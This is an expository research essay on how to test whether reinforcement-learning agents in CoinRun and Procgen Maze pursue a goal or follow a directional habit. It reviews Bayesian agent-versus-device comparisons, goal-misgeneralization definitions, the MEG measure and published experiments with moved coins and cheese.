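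Suppose the agent moves in a 10×10 grid and has four actions. Each hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 1/30 to each of the other three, to allow for mistakes. The tester gives a directional bias and a target equal prior probability. Within each group, the prior is split evenly, so each of the four directions gets 1/4 and each of the 100 target cells gets 1/100. Only one of the cells fits the whole run.

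The agent starts by going right. Both "right" and the fitting cell predict this, so every step multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1. However long the straight run, the odds stay at their starting value of

$$\frac{1/100}{1/4}=\frac{1}{25}.$$

The odds are 25 to 1 against the target hypothesis because it had to specify one cell out of a hundred. In the standard CoinRun levels, both hypotheses give the agent's actions the same probability, so even a thousand steps would leave these odds unchanged.

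Now the agent moves up, as the route to the cell requires, while the bias still predicts "right". The odds in favour of the target rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ (1/30) = 27. One such step makes them about even, and a second raises them to 729/25, or about 29 to 1.

The tester has left out the most serious rival, so what looks like a good result for two steps may not be one. That rival is a rule with a favoured direction and a second choice for when the first is blocked, such as "right, but up if blocked". There are 4 × 3 = 12 such rules, so each gets a prior of 1/12 within its group. The target's starting odds against the one that fits are 12/100, or about 1 to 8. How those odds change depends on what was to the agent's right when it went up.

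| What the agent did | Target against "right" | Target against "right, but up if blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Straight steps only | 1 to 25 | 1 to 8 |
| Then two steps up, with a wall on the right | 29 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Then two steps up, with the right side open | 29 to 1 | 87 to 1 |

In the second row, the apparent evidence for a target disappears because the conditional bias predicted both turns. If the way right was open at one of the two squares and closed at the other, the evidence favors the target by only about 3 to 1. A tester who compared the target only with a fixed bias would report 29 to 1 in all of these cases.

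The result also depends on the assumed error rate. If the hypotheses assign probability 0.7 to the predicted action and 0.1 to each of the others, a disputed step changes the odds by a factor of 7 instead of 27, and two such steps leave the target only about 2 to 1 ahead of a fixed bias. Estimating the error rate from levels where the rules agree is therefore safer than choosing it by hand. Multiplying the factors also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring squares that look alike. This is another reason to use disputed squares from many levels.

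### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) worked out a more general version of this calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a *device* by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. Their aim is to find which description better predicts a system's observed behaviour, given the observer's initial assumptions, not to identify a difference in what the systems are made of.

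Neither category contains just one hypothesis. The *agent mixture* averages the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of observations and actions, over many possible goals, and the *device mixture* averages it over many input-output rules. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a small gridworld containing four coloured balloons, which are the only possible goals. For each goal, the model agent takes an optimal action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of $\varepsilon$, so they don't have to pick an error rate. With four actions and one optimal action at each step, a trajectory of $T$ steps of which $T^+$ are optimal then has the probability

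$$p(\tau\mid \text{goal})=\left(\frac13\right)^{T-T^+}\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

A device responds only to its last action and the kind of cell ahead of it in that direction. Six kinds of cell and four actions give 24 contexts and about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. This model also allows for errors.

The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths to see how the method would classify them. It classified running in circles for 25 steps as a device, and did the same for turning whenever a wall was in front. It classified going straight to a balloon as an agent, by about 940 to 1, and still favored an agent when a trip to another balloon took 66 steps instead of the 36 needed. Neither description was much use for 100 random steps, and the device had a probability of 0.92.

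In an example from Orseau and colleagues, a path led most of the way to one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted better when the model agent had to keep the same goal throughout. When the model agent could occasionally switch goals, the agent description fitted better by a very wide margin. The path was identical, so the result changed only because the list of hypotheses did. Adding the conditional bias in the worked example showed the same sensitivity to the list, though that addition counted against the target.

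### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use these mixtures to define goal misgeneralization formally (Definition 2.1). A policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and the agent mixture accounts for its behaviour there better than the device mixture does. This comparison is meant to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill.

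They tried the definition in the gridworld where the policy with a memorized path got stuck. It has 20×20 squares, and every accessible one counts as a possible goal. Orseau himself ran the experiment. It used four types of scripted trajectory:

- *In-distribution*: the goal stays at its training position, and the policy takes the shortest path to it from a random start.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the goal moves, but the policy takes the shortest path to the old position.
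- *Capability failure*: the policy has memorized one path from a fixed start. From a random start, it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the memorized path, which it then follows to the goal.
- *Robust*: the policy takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever the goal is.

The table gives their results. A lower number in the first two columns means that the description fits better.

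| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ | $P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition works as its designers intended in these four cases. It classifies the policy that heads for the old goal position as goal-directed, but not the lost policy. However, the lost policy combines a memorized path with random moves, and none of the four trajectories comes from a directional bias. The experiment therefore shows that the mixtures can separate competent navigation from mostly random wandering, which is much easier than separating navigation from a competent habit of moving right. The trajectories were also written to imitate behaviour seen in Maze, and the experiment did not apply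 the definition to the trained CoinRun or maze networks.

A directional bias would fit naturally among the devices, as a rule that outputs "right" in every context. A conditional bias such as "right, but up if blocked" is harder to represent because a device observes too little. If the wall on the right is several squares high, then after one step up the device is facing up and can't observe whether the way right is still closed. It can press "right" again and risk bumping into the wall, or keep going up and risk missing the opening. A policy that sees all four neighbouring squares climbs the wall without bumping and turns right at the first opening. No deterministic rule in the device mixture moves this way, so the mixture gives such a run too low a probability. Some of that shortfall could then count as evidence for a target. Anyone using the method on CoinRun or Maze should give the devices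 a view of the surroundings at least as wide as the one the conditional bias under test uses.

The choice of goals has an equally large effect. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line, all in the same context, and stops at a goal. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, this run has a probability of 1/286 in the device mixture. With four possible goals, its probability in the agent mixture is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, which favors the agent by 6.5 to 1. With 400 possible goals, only one of which fits, the same run has a probability of about 1/4,400 in the agent mixture, which favors the device by 15 to 1.

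Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective. They also consider a prior based on the length of the shortest program that produces each rule. This is less arbitrary than a hand-made list, but any agent can be written as a device by adding a general planning program to the description of its goal, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most the length of that program. If the prior also penalizes long computations, it can penalize devices for planning without penalizing agents for it, and then almost everything looks like an agent. They suggest correcting for this with an extra penalty on the agents' goals, which is sensible, but the observer also has to choose the size of that penalty.

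Langosco and colleagues write that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments, since the tester has to work out the best action for every candidate goal. Intractability is a much less serious problem in Maze than in CoinRun. Even a 25×25 maze has only a few hundred open squares, and a computer can find the route to each of them almost instantly. In CoinRun, the best action towards a given spot also depends on the character's speed and the moving enemies, which makes it hard to compute. A tester there would do better to compare a few well-specified rules at chosen junctions than to attempt the full mixtures.

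### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness and later measures

A newer measure avoids the device mixture entirely. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than uniform random guessing does. For a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes, they consider the policies that achieve a given average utility while being otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, such a policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better action. The *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ is its predictability under the best-fitting $\beta$, minus its predictability under random guessing:

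$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its average log probability under the best-fitting policy is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

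Fitting $\beta$ is better than assuming a 10 per cent error rate, but MEG compares an agent's behaviour with random behaviour, so an agent with a directional bias can also score highly. Suppose an agent with four available actions presses "right" ten times in a corridor with a supposed target at the end. Its MEG for that target is 10 log 4, about 13.9, which is the maximum and the same as an agent steering for the target would get. High MEG therefore doesn't rule out a bias unless the levels contain disputed squares. Even on those levels, the tester should calculate how well the conditional bias predicts the same moves and compare the two scores.

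MEG also gives a policy that reliably avoids an outcome as high a score as one that reliably achieves it. In a moved-start test, an agent with a bias would therefore score as strongly directed towards the place it is leaving. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative when a policy does worse than random.

Their second experiment shows how the definition of a target affects its score. They used CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the MEG of an optimal policy for that region fell, because a bigger region is easier to reach by accident. When they searched over many utility functions for the one that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the policy was heading for the nearest squares of the region.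 A hypothesis such as "somewhere on the right-hand side" therefore gets a low score for a success that a more precise hypothesis would have predicted better.

MacDermott and colleagues also point out that MEG describes behaviour in the distribution where it is measured, so the coin and the end of the level will score almost the same in the standard CoinRun levels. They suggest that changing the environment, which is the main task for a tester with a level editor, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

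*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than random. A system can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly. Measuring skill separately is useful here too, and the mazes in which both rules agree serve that purpose. The measure itself doesn't transfer easily, because it is designed for systems that take a task as part of their input, and nobody can instruct a CoinRun agent to fetch the coin.

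The 2026 gridworld evaluation of language models counts optimal steps and also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's action probabilities and the optimal ones, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. A tester could apply this measure directly to a maze agent's output. But closeness to the optimal policy has the same weakness as high MEG, because in an easy level a conditional bias may be just as close. To distinguish the two, a tester can take the difference between the agent's divergence from the shortest-path follower and its divergence from the best conditional bias.

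Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. They argue that it reflects only how well a formal model fits a system, and that it depends heavily on which model is chosen. In one of their examples, a mouse in a grid with no cheese has an MEG of 0 for cheese whatever it does, so the score can't show whether the mouse was looking for any. Another problem is granularity, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

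There is a good case against reading a single score as the amount of goal-directedness an agent contains. The objection is much weaker when a tester compares two stated rules, because the tester then wants to know how well each rule fits relative to the other. Testers can build more levels to distinguish coarse targets from fine ones. For example, "the top-right square" and "the top-right region" predict different routes in a maze where a long wall separates that square from the rest of the region.

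## CoinRun under the tests

Nobody appears to have scored a trained CoinRun agent against rival rules in this way. But several teams have altered the game and recorded their agents' behavior, and their results eliminate some of the rules. The teams trained separate networks on two slightly different versions of the game, so a result for one agent probably, but not certainly, holds for the others.

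A fixed bias is the easiest explanation to rule out. The blind agents, which could only have a fixed bias, finished about half of their levels. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a sighted agent that failed only about 1 level in 200. When they edited its network to weaken its response to saws, it failed because of saws in 12.76 per cent of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. The agent's actions therefore depend on the hazards around it, so its rule is at least a conditional bias. Whether it also has a destination remains open.

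### Running through the end wall

In the standard levels, the coin sits next to a wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues made this wall permeable and tested their trained agent without further training. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the agent would stop at the wall less than 2.6 per cent of the time.

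The critic's output didn't match this behaviour. In the typical run that Langosco and colleagues plot, the value estimate peaked around time step 35, when the character was just left of the wall. An agent acting on those estimates would have stayed at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through, but the actor kept going right.

This is good evidence that the wall is not the actor's target. The wall was a serious candidate because every training level had one in the same place and a network can easily detect it. Hilton and colleagues sorted the activity in one layer of their own network into 16 features and found that one feature responded to long left-facing walls and another to short ones.

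The agent's entry into the wall is weak evidence for distinguishing a bias from a target. In training, the agent had to press "right" just before the end because the coin was there, so it would probably press "right" at that spot in either case. The fact that it kept pressing "right" afterwards is more informative, but doesn't rule out the open-ended target "as far right as possible".

### What the critic's peak means

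Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

One could take this to mean that the network has the end of the level as its destination, and that the actor somehow fails to act on it. But a critic forecasts reward, and in CoinRun all of the reward comes at the end. Training counted a reward one step later as worth 0.999 times as much, so a coin 100 steps away was worth

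$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

of a coin within reach. The character also has to survive whatever lies in between. Any accurate critic will therefore give higher estimates as the end approaches, regardless of how the actor gets there.

The 950 images show that the critic bases its forecast on the end of the level rather than the coin. "Location proxy" is a fair name for that cue, but it isn't a navigational target, because the critic doesn't choose any moves. Using the critic's peak to predict where the agent would stop would have given the wrong answer all 114 times.

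The finding about the coin seems to conflict with the results of Hilton and colleagues, whose network had a feature that responded strongly to coins. Their critic's estimate also tended to rise when a coin was visible. In one run, it jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

The training levels explain much of the conflict, because every one ends with both a coin and a long wall. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both methods give the same estimate in the training levels but different estimates when the coin is somewhere else. A coin's apparent influence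 in standard levels is therefore a poor guide to its influence without the wall.

Langosco and colleagues made their own maps of which pixels affected the critic's value estimate, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They treat these maps cautiously because even saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, and they acknowledge that the coin may have some effect.

In 2021, Koch and colleagues tested the actor more directly by running Hilton and colleagues' published model in levels with moved coins. Like their own agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by accident. A network can evidently detect coins, and even have a critic that responds to them, without steering towards them.

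A commenter on the project's online write-up pointed out a flaw in this check. The published model was trained on the original CoinRun, which has a speed display, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which has none. The experimenters had therefore changed both the coin's position and the display. The result probably stands, since it's hard to see why a missing speed display would make a coin-seeking agent run past coins while still dodging enemies. Moving the coin in the original version would remove the doubt.

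### Training with some of the coins moved

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on sets of levels, varying the share of levels that had the coin in a random place. They tested every agent with the coin always in a random place, and counted how often it missed the coin and went to the end. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced these failures. One reader of the 2021 write-up estimated that they fell to about a third. Moving the coin in more levels reduced them further.

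Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found much the same using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their standard agent also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When they placed the training coins at random within the rightmost fifth of the level, the resulting agent went for coins wherever they were.

So a network of this kind can learn to act on the coin's position, and it doesn't need many examples. The standard agent's failure therefore can't be put down to an inability to tell where the coin is, whereas some of the rats in the shifted mazes may have failed because the two test positions looked alike to them. But the agents that learned from moved coins are different agents, and their success doesn't show whether the standard agent has a bias to the right or an open-ended target, since neither involves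 the coin.

### The small surplus over an invisible coin

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even their standard agent, which had never trained with a moved coin, missed the coin slightly less often than such a policy would.

If the difference is real, the agent isn't completely indifferent to coins, and a rule that mentions only walls and hazards is slightly wrong. The most modest explanation is that the agent responds to coins only at short range. Every successful training run ended with the character reaching a coin, sometimes perhaps with a small jump, and a nearby coin might trigger the same final moves in the middle of a level. That would still be a conditional bias. A second possibility is a mixture in which the agent occasionally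 heads for a coin from further away. A third is that the coin changes the agent's timing without attracting it, for instance by making it jump a little earlier, which leads to a few more chance collisions with it.

Shah and colleagues tested their own standard agent with the invisible coin. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same whether or not it could see the coin, and they concluded that it had collected coins only by running into them. This makes a strong pull towards coins unlikely. It doesn't exclude a weak one, because two samples of 1,000 episodes can easily differ by a couple of percentage points by chance, and their agent was a different network.

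The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues has no memory, so a much more precise test is possible using single images. A tester could take an image containing a coin, paint the coin out, and compare the actor's probabilities for the two versions. Repeating this with coins at many distances and directions would show how far the coin's influence reaches. If the influence disappears beyond a few squares, the surplus comes from a local habit. If a distant coin makes the agent take a path that first leads away from it, the agent has an object target at least some of the time.

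### Coin counts and a policy of random rightward moves

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a simpler comparison. They trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had done and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels. A control policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected it in 55.50 per cent.

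The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the standard error is about 0.3 points if the control also ran on 50,000 levels. But the agent needn't be seeking coins to produce this difference. An agent that avoids enemies and lava gets through more of each level and so passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this explanation and call it plausible.

We can't tell from the two percentages alone which policy is better at picking up coins in its path. As a made-up example, suppose the random policy survives long enough to pass the coin's position in 70 per cent of levels, and the trained agent does so in 95 per cent. The random policy then collects 55.5/70 = 79 per cent of the coins it could have reached, and the trained agent only 59.1/95 = 62 per cent. The trained agent would then be worse, perhaps because it jumps over more coins. With some other survival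 rates, it would be better.

It would be more useful to know how often each policy reached the end. In a test run, the agent can get the coin, die or get stuck, or reach the end without the coin. Armstrong and colleagues report only how often it got the coin, so we don't know how the other 41 per cent of the trained agent's runs and 44.5 per cent of the random policy's runs finished. If most of those runs reached the end for the trained agent but finished in lava for the random policy, the two would be playing very differently despite their similar scores. Langosco and colleagues do count arrivals at the end without the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their own score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' earlier paper, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed it had used a different baseline but considered the new scoring method reasonable.

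Counting how often the agent reaches the right-hand end would show how much skill it adds to a simple rightward habit. This wouldn't distinguish a conditional bias from a target at that end, since a skilled agent would arrive there in either case. Coin counts are even less useful for this, because they only distinguish seeking coins from going right.

Armstrong also has a commercial interest in the results, because he works for Aligned AI, the company whose proprietary method, ACE, is the paper's main subject. ACE derived two candidate rewards from the standard agent's training data and images of the new levels, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. A human picked the second, and an agent then trained on it collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, but they first subtract the random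 policy's score from both, which leaves 16.20 and 3.63 points. Without that subtraction, the improvement is from 59 to 72 per cent. The company gained from a comparison that made the standard agent look little better than chance, though this doesn't cast doubt on that agent's score.

The individual runs are more interesting than the totals. In one, the standard agent reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent. An agent that moves right and jumps at obstacles would do this, but so would one that tries to get as far right as possible, because it can't get any further right. In randomly selected runs from the DeepMind replication, on the page *CoinRun videos*, the agent similarly goes to the end of the level and time runs out.

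Placing the coin behind the agent is a weak test of whether it seeks coins. Hilton and colleagues observed that coins never appear in the left half of the images their agent receives in normal play, since the coin is always ahead. A network that had learned to go for coins ahead of it might therefore fail to respond to one behind. The agents also run past coins that lie ahead, which is much better evidence that they aren't seeking coins.

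In another run, the standard agent stops to the left of some monsters and stays there. The ACE agent jumps straight to a coin near them, which ends the level before they can reach it. A fixed bias can't explain the standard agent's behaviour, because an agent with that bias would carry on into the monsters. A conditional bias can, if one of its exceptions is to stop near enemies. An agent with an open-ended target might also stop if it couldn't find a safe way past, so the run doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. It is also a single example that the researchers chose for illustration.

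### Does any level require going left?

None of these experiments distinguishes the bias from the open-ended target, and the standard levels can do so only if some of them require the agent to go left in order to get further right. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the original game's generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections in the level, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear.

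By this description, a level is a strip of ground that rises and falls between the start and the coin, and the route never needs to double back. Coins also never appear in the left half of the screen, which fits this because the agent doesn't have to go past the coin and return. Stepping left can still help the agent avoid an enemy or correct a jump. Cobbe and colleagues don't state outright that every level can be finished without a longer retreat, but it is a fairly safe inference. They released the game's code, so anyone can check it by having a program search each generated level for a route that never goes left.

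Cobbe and colleagues also made a harder variant called CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins across platforms, so the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Agents with memory learned to play it well, although their performance took about 6 billion time steps of training to level off. Their success isn't evidence about the standard CoinRun agent's target, because they got rewards for going back and the standard agent never did.

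No published experiment seems to have put a standard CoinRun agent through a detour test in which it must first go left. Such a level would be easy to design. The character starts on the ground at the mouth of a covered passage that runs right for several squares and ends in solid rock. To the left, steps lead up and away from the passage. From the top step, the character can jump to the right onto the passage's roof, which it can't reach from the ground, and run over the rock to the end of the level.

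An agent with a conditional bias goes into the passage, because right is open. An agent with the open-ended target goes left and climbs the steps. The level has to meet a few conditions for this to be a fair test:

- The steps, the roof and the end of the passage must all fit in one image. The agent has no memory and can't take account of a dead end that is off the screen.
- The passage should be deep enough that the agent won't wander out by chance. By the earlier calculation for blind alleys, one five squares deep would hold a biased agent, on average, for more than twice CoinRun's time limit. The character's speed and jumps make this a rough guide only.
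- There should be a twin level that is the same except that the far end of the passage is open. If the agent is equally likely to go left in both, the dead end isn't affecting its choice.
- An agent that trained with moved coins should also play the level, with a coin on the roof. If even that agent can't manage the steps, the level is too hard to be informative.

One of the two possible results would be stronger evidence than the other. If the standard agent took the steps in the closed level and the passage in the open one, its behavior would be very hard to explain without a target. If it went into the passage both times, it might have a bias, or it might have an open-ended target and lack the skill to pursue it by going left, having never needed to. The ACE agent did go back to the left for a coin, but only after training on a reward for reaching it. A tester could make the second result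 more informative by starting with easier levels, where the way round begins only a step or two to the left, and gradually increasing the distance.

### The readings that survive

The experiments rule out a fixed bias in the actor and make it very unlikely that its target is the end wall. The coin isn't its main target either, though the actor could still be weakly drawn to nearby coins. The two plausible explanations left are a conditional bias to the right and an open-ended target of getting as far right as possible.

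The conditional bias is more likely. To have the open-ended target, the network would need to recognize when a path to the right is a dead end and when a path to the left eventually leads further right. If the standard levels never require a retreat, an agent with that ability would have earned no more reward than one that pressed right and dealt with hazards as they came up. Training could still have produced the ability as a by-product, so the open-ended target is less likely but not ruled out. In the level with the covered passage, a standard CoinRun agent should therefore run in and keep jumping at the rock until time runs out.

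## The maze agents under the tests

Many random Maze levels happen to be detour tests, which CoinRun lacks, because the only route to the top-right corner goes left or down for a while. But the researchers mostly reported where their agents ended up, not what the agents did at each junction, so some of the evidence has to come from the structure of the mazes.

### The corner-square agent

Langosco and colleagues saw this agent ignore the moved cheese and go to the corner, and agents retrained with different random seeds did the same. They describe the behaviour in words, without a success rate or a breakdown by maze size.

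The rest is inference. By the earlier counts, up and right moves are enough in all mazes of 2×2 rooms, 89 per cent of those with 3×3 rooms and 72 per cent of those with 4×4. Procgen's mazes come in twelve sizes, up to 13×13 rooms. If all sizes are equally common and the share stays at or below 72 per cent in the larger ones, a policy that never steps left or down can succeed in at most

$$\frac{100+89+10\times 72}{12}\approx 76$$

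per cent of levels. The real ceiling must be lower, since the share keeps falling as mazes grow. A fixed up-and-right bias would do much worse still, because it chooses between up and right at random.

An agent with a conditional bias can go left or down when its way is blocked, so this ceiling doesn't apply to it. Its main problem is blind alleys. Each room adds two squares to a corridor, so an alley two rooms deep is four squares long. An agent following the rule "right if open, otherwise left", with the same 80 and 20 per cent probabilities as before, needs an average of 560 steps to get out of one. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trained agents on a variant of Maze, gives the episode length as 500 steps. An agent with this rule would often fail the level at the first such alley, and large mazes contain many of them.

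An agent that nearly always reaches the corner of large, unfamiliar mazes must therefore choose correctly at diagnostic junctions, including those where the path to the right is open but wrong. Nobody has published the corner-square agent's success rate, which would confirm this. The nearest measurement comes from the 5×5-region agent, which Mini and colleagues tested in 10,000 mazes. It always reached the cheese when it was in the top-right 5×5 squares, and to get there it had to cross the same kinds of maze from the same starting square. The two agents are different networks with the same design, so this result shows that such a network can learn to make these choices. It makes the description by Langosco and colleagues easy to believe but doesn't confirm it.

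The corner-square agent's behaviour therefore fits a navigational target much better than either kind of bias. Its target could be the corner itself or getting as far up and right as possible, and both lead to the same square in Procgen's mazes.

### Widening the cheese region

The agents trained with wider cheese regions show roughly how much the cheese's position must vary in training before agents stop going to the corner. Langosco and colleagues plot results for regions from 1 to 16 squares wide, one more size than the 15 networks that Mini and colleagues list. Agents trained on larger regions found the cheese more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents still headed for the corner when doing so no longer guaranteed a reward.

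For the smallest regions, the shape of the mazes makes the result less surprising. The top-right 2×2 squares are the corner room, two squares that may be openings into it, and one that is always wall. The mouse must enter the corner through one of the openings. The cheese is therefore in the corner, in the opening the mouse comes through or, if there are two openings, in the other one, a step beyond the corner. An agent that went to the corner without looking for cheese would rarely miss it, and never by more than one step. In a 3×3 region, which has four rooms, the cheese can be several squares off the mouse's route.

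The behaviour changes at the same point. Mini and colleagues found that the networks trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. They left these two out of an analysis of what makes an agent pursue distant cheese, and kept all 13 networks from 3×3 upwards. So the agents seem to have started responding to distant cheese at the region size where ignoring nearby cheese began to reduce their reward in training. With only one network for each size, the match could be a coincidence.

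At the other end of the range, a 15×15 region covers the entire maze in seven of the twelve sizes, so in most of its training mazes the agent could find cheese anywhere. Even this agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner. The same was true of the other 12 networks, each tested on about 550 mazes. All of them may have kept some tendency to go to the corner. But an agent that always tried to reach the cheese and sometimes got lost would produce the same pattern, because cheese can only be very far from the corner in a large maze, and large mazes are harder.

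### An arrow at every square

Mini and colleagues chose the 5×5-region agent for closer study because it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Watching individual runs was a slow way to learn about it, partly because the agent picks its actions at random from its probabilities. They therefore placed the mouse on every free square $s$ of a maze in turn, read the action probabilities from the actor, and drew an arrow with the components

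$$\big(\pi(\text{right}\mid s)-\pi(\text{left}\mid s),\ \ \pi(\text{up}\mid s)-\pi(\text{down}\mid s)\big).$$

The result is a *vector field*, a map of which way the agent tends to move from each square. A long arrow means the agent nearly always moves in that direction. A missing arrow can mean that the agent stays put or that it is equally likely to go left and right.

Because the agent has no memory, each arrow shows what it would do if it began the level on that square. A vector field is therefore a moved-start test from every free square at once, which means 337 squares in the largest mazes. If the agent had a single target, following the arrows along the corridors from any square would lead to the same stopping point. If it had a conditional bias to the upper right, there would be many stopping points, one at each dead end that ran up or right.

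In most of the published plots, the arrows from most of the maze lead to the upper right, even through corridors that run the other way for a while. Close to the cheese, they turn towards it. The arrows therefore often have two end points, one in the upper right and one at the cheese, each reached from a different part of the maze. The part that leads to the cheese can be small. In one maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner from a square only three squares north of the cheese.

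Mini and colleagues chose to plot mazes that were interesting and small enough to read. They warn that this selection is not representative, since the agent goes to the cheese in many test mazes. A count of resting places over a random sample of mazes would be more informative, and the plots contain everything needed to make one.

In the maze generated from seed 0, the agent settles in a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the top-right 5×5 squares, although the corner is open and the cheese is elsewhere. The arrows away from the cheese converge on this dead end. Mini and colleagues had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed cases like this as exceptions. They later called that a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

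An agent with a bias to the right could end up in the dead end, but so could one that seeks the corner and misreads part of the maze. An experimenter could distinguish the two by changing the distant walls so that the dead end led to the corner, or by moving the dead end to the left. Neither change appears in the published work on this maze.

*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy*, a later project on the same network, describes the agent as getting stuck in an unexpected part of the maze "very rarely", but gives no count. Mini and colleagues found the same behavior in several mazes. Maze 0 is the first on the list, so they presumably didn't choose it for being odd, and a very rare failure there would be a little surprising.

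The agent's perfect score for cheese in the top-right squares suggests a partial explanation. In training, the cheese was always in that region, so the agent could have used it as a guide over the last stretch or the whole route. The cheese can't guide the agent there when it is elsewhere. The corner-square agent must be able to navigate without this guide, because it reaches the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

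### Cheese or corner at the decision square

To find out when the 5×5-region agent goes to the cheese, Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese lay on the way to the corner, because the agent didn't have to choose between them, and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. Each of the remaining 5,239 mazes has a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

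The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where the cheese and the corner conflict, even though it had never met cheese outside the top-right region in training. Describing it as an agent that heads for the corner and ignores cheese is therefore wrong for most of these mazes. Luck probably explains little of this. A randomly moving agent often finds the goal in a 5×5 maze, but the smallest mazes in the sample were 7×7, because 5×5 mazes lie entirely within the excluded region.

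Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the layout. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a fitted coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They fitted it to 80 per cent of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. Three features raised this to 82.4 per cent:

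- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three features was larger. The researchers dropped the features one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Features in the regression | Correct predictions |
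|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

So the agent's choice depends on the maze in a way that someone can specify in advance, as a mixture of rules requires. Using the three features to predict the choice removes nearly two fifths of the errors. Some of the remaining errors must come from randomness in the agent's actions, which no feature of the maze could predict.

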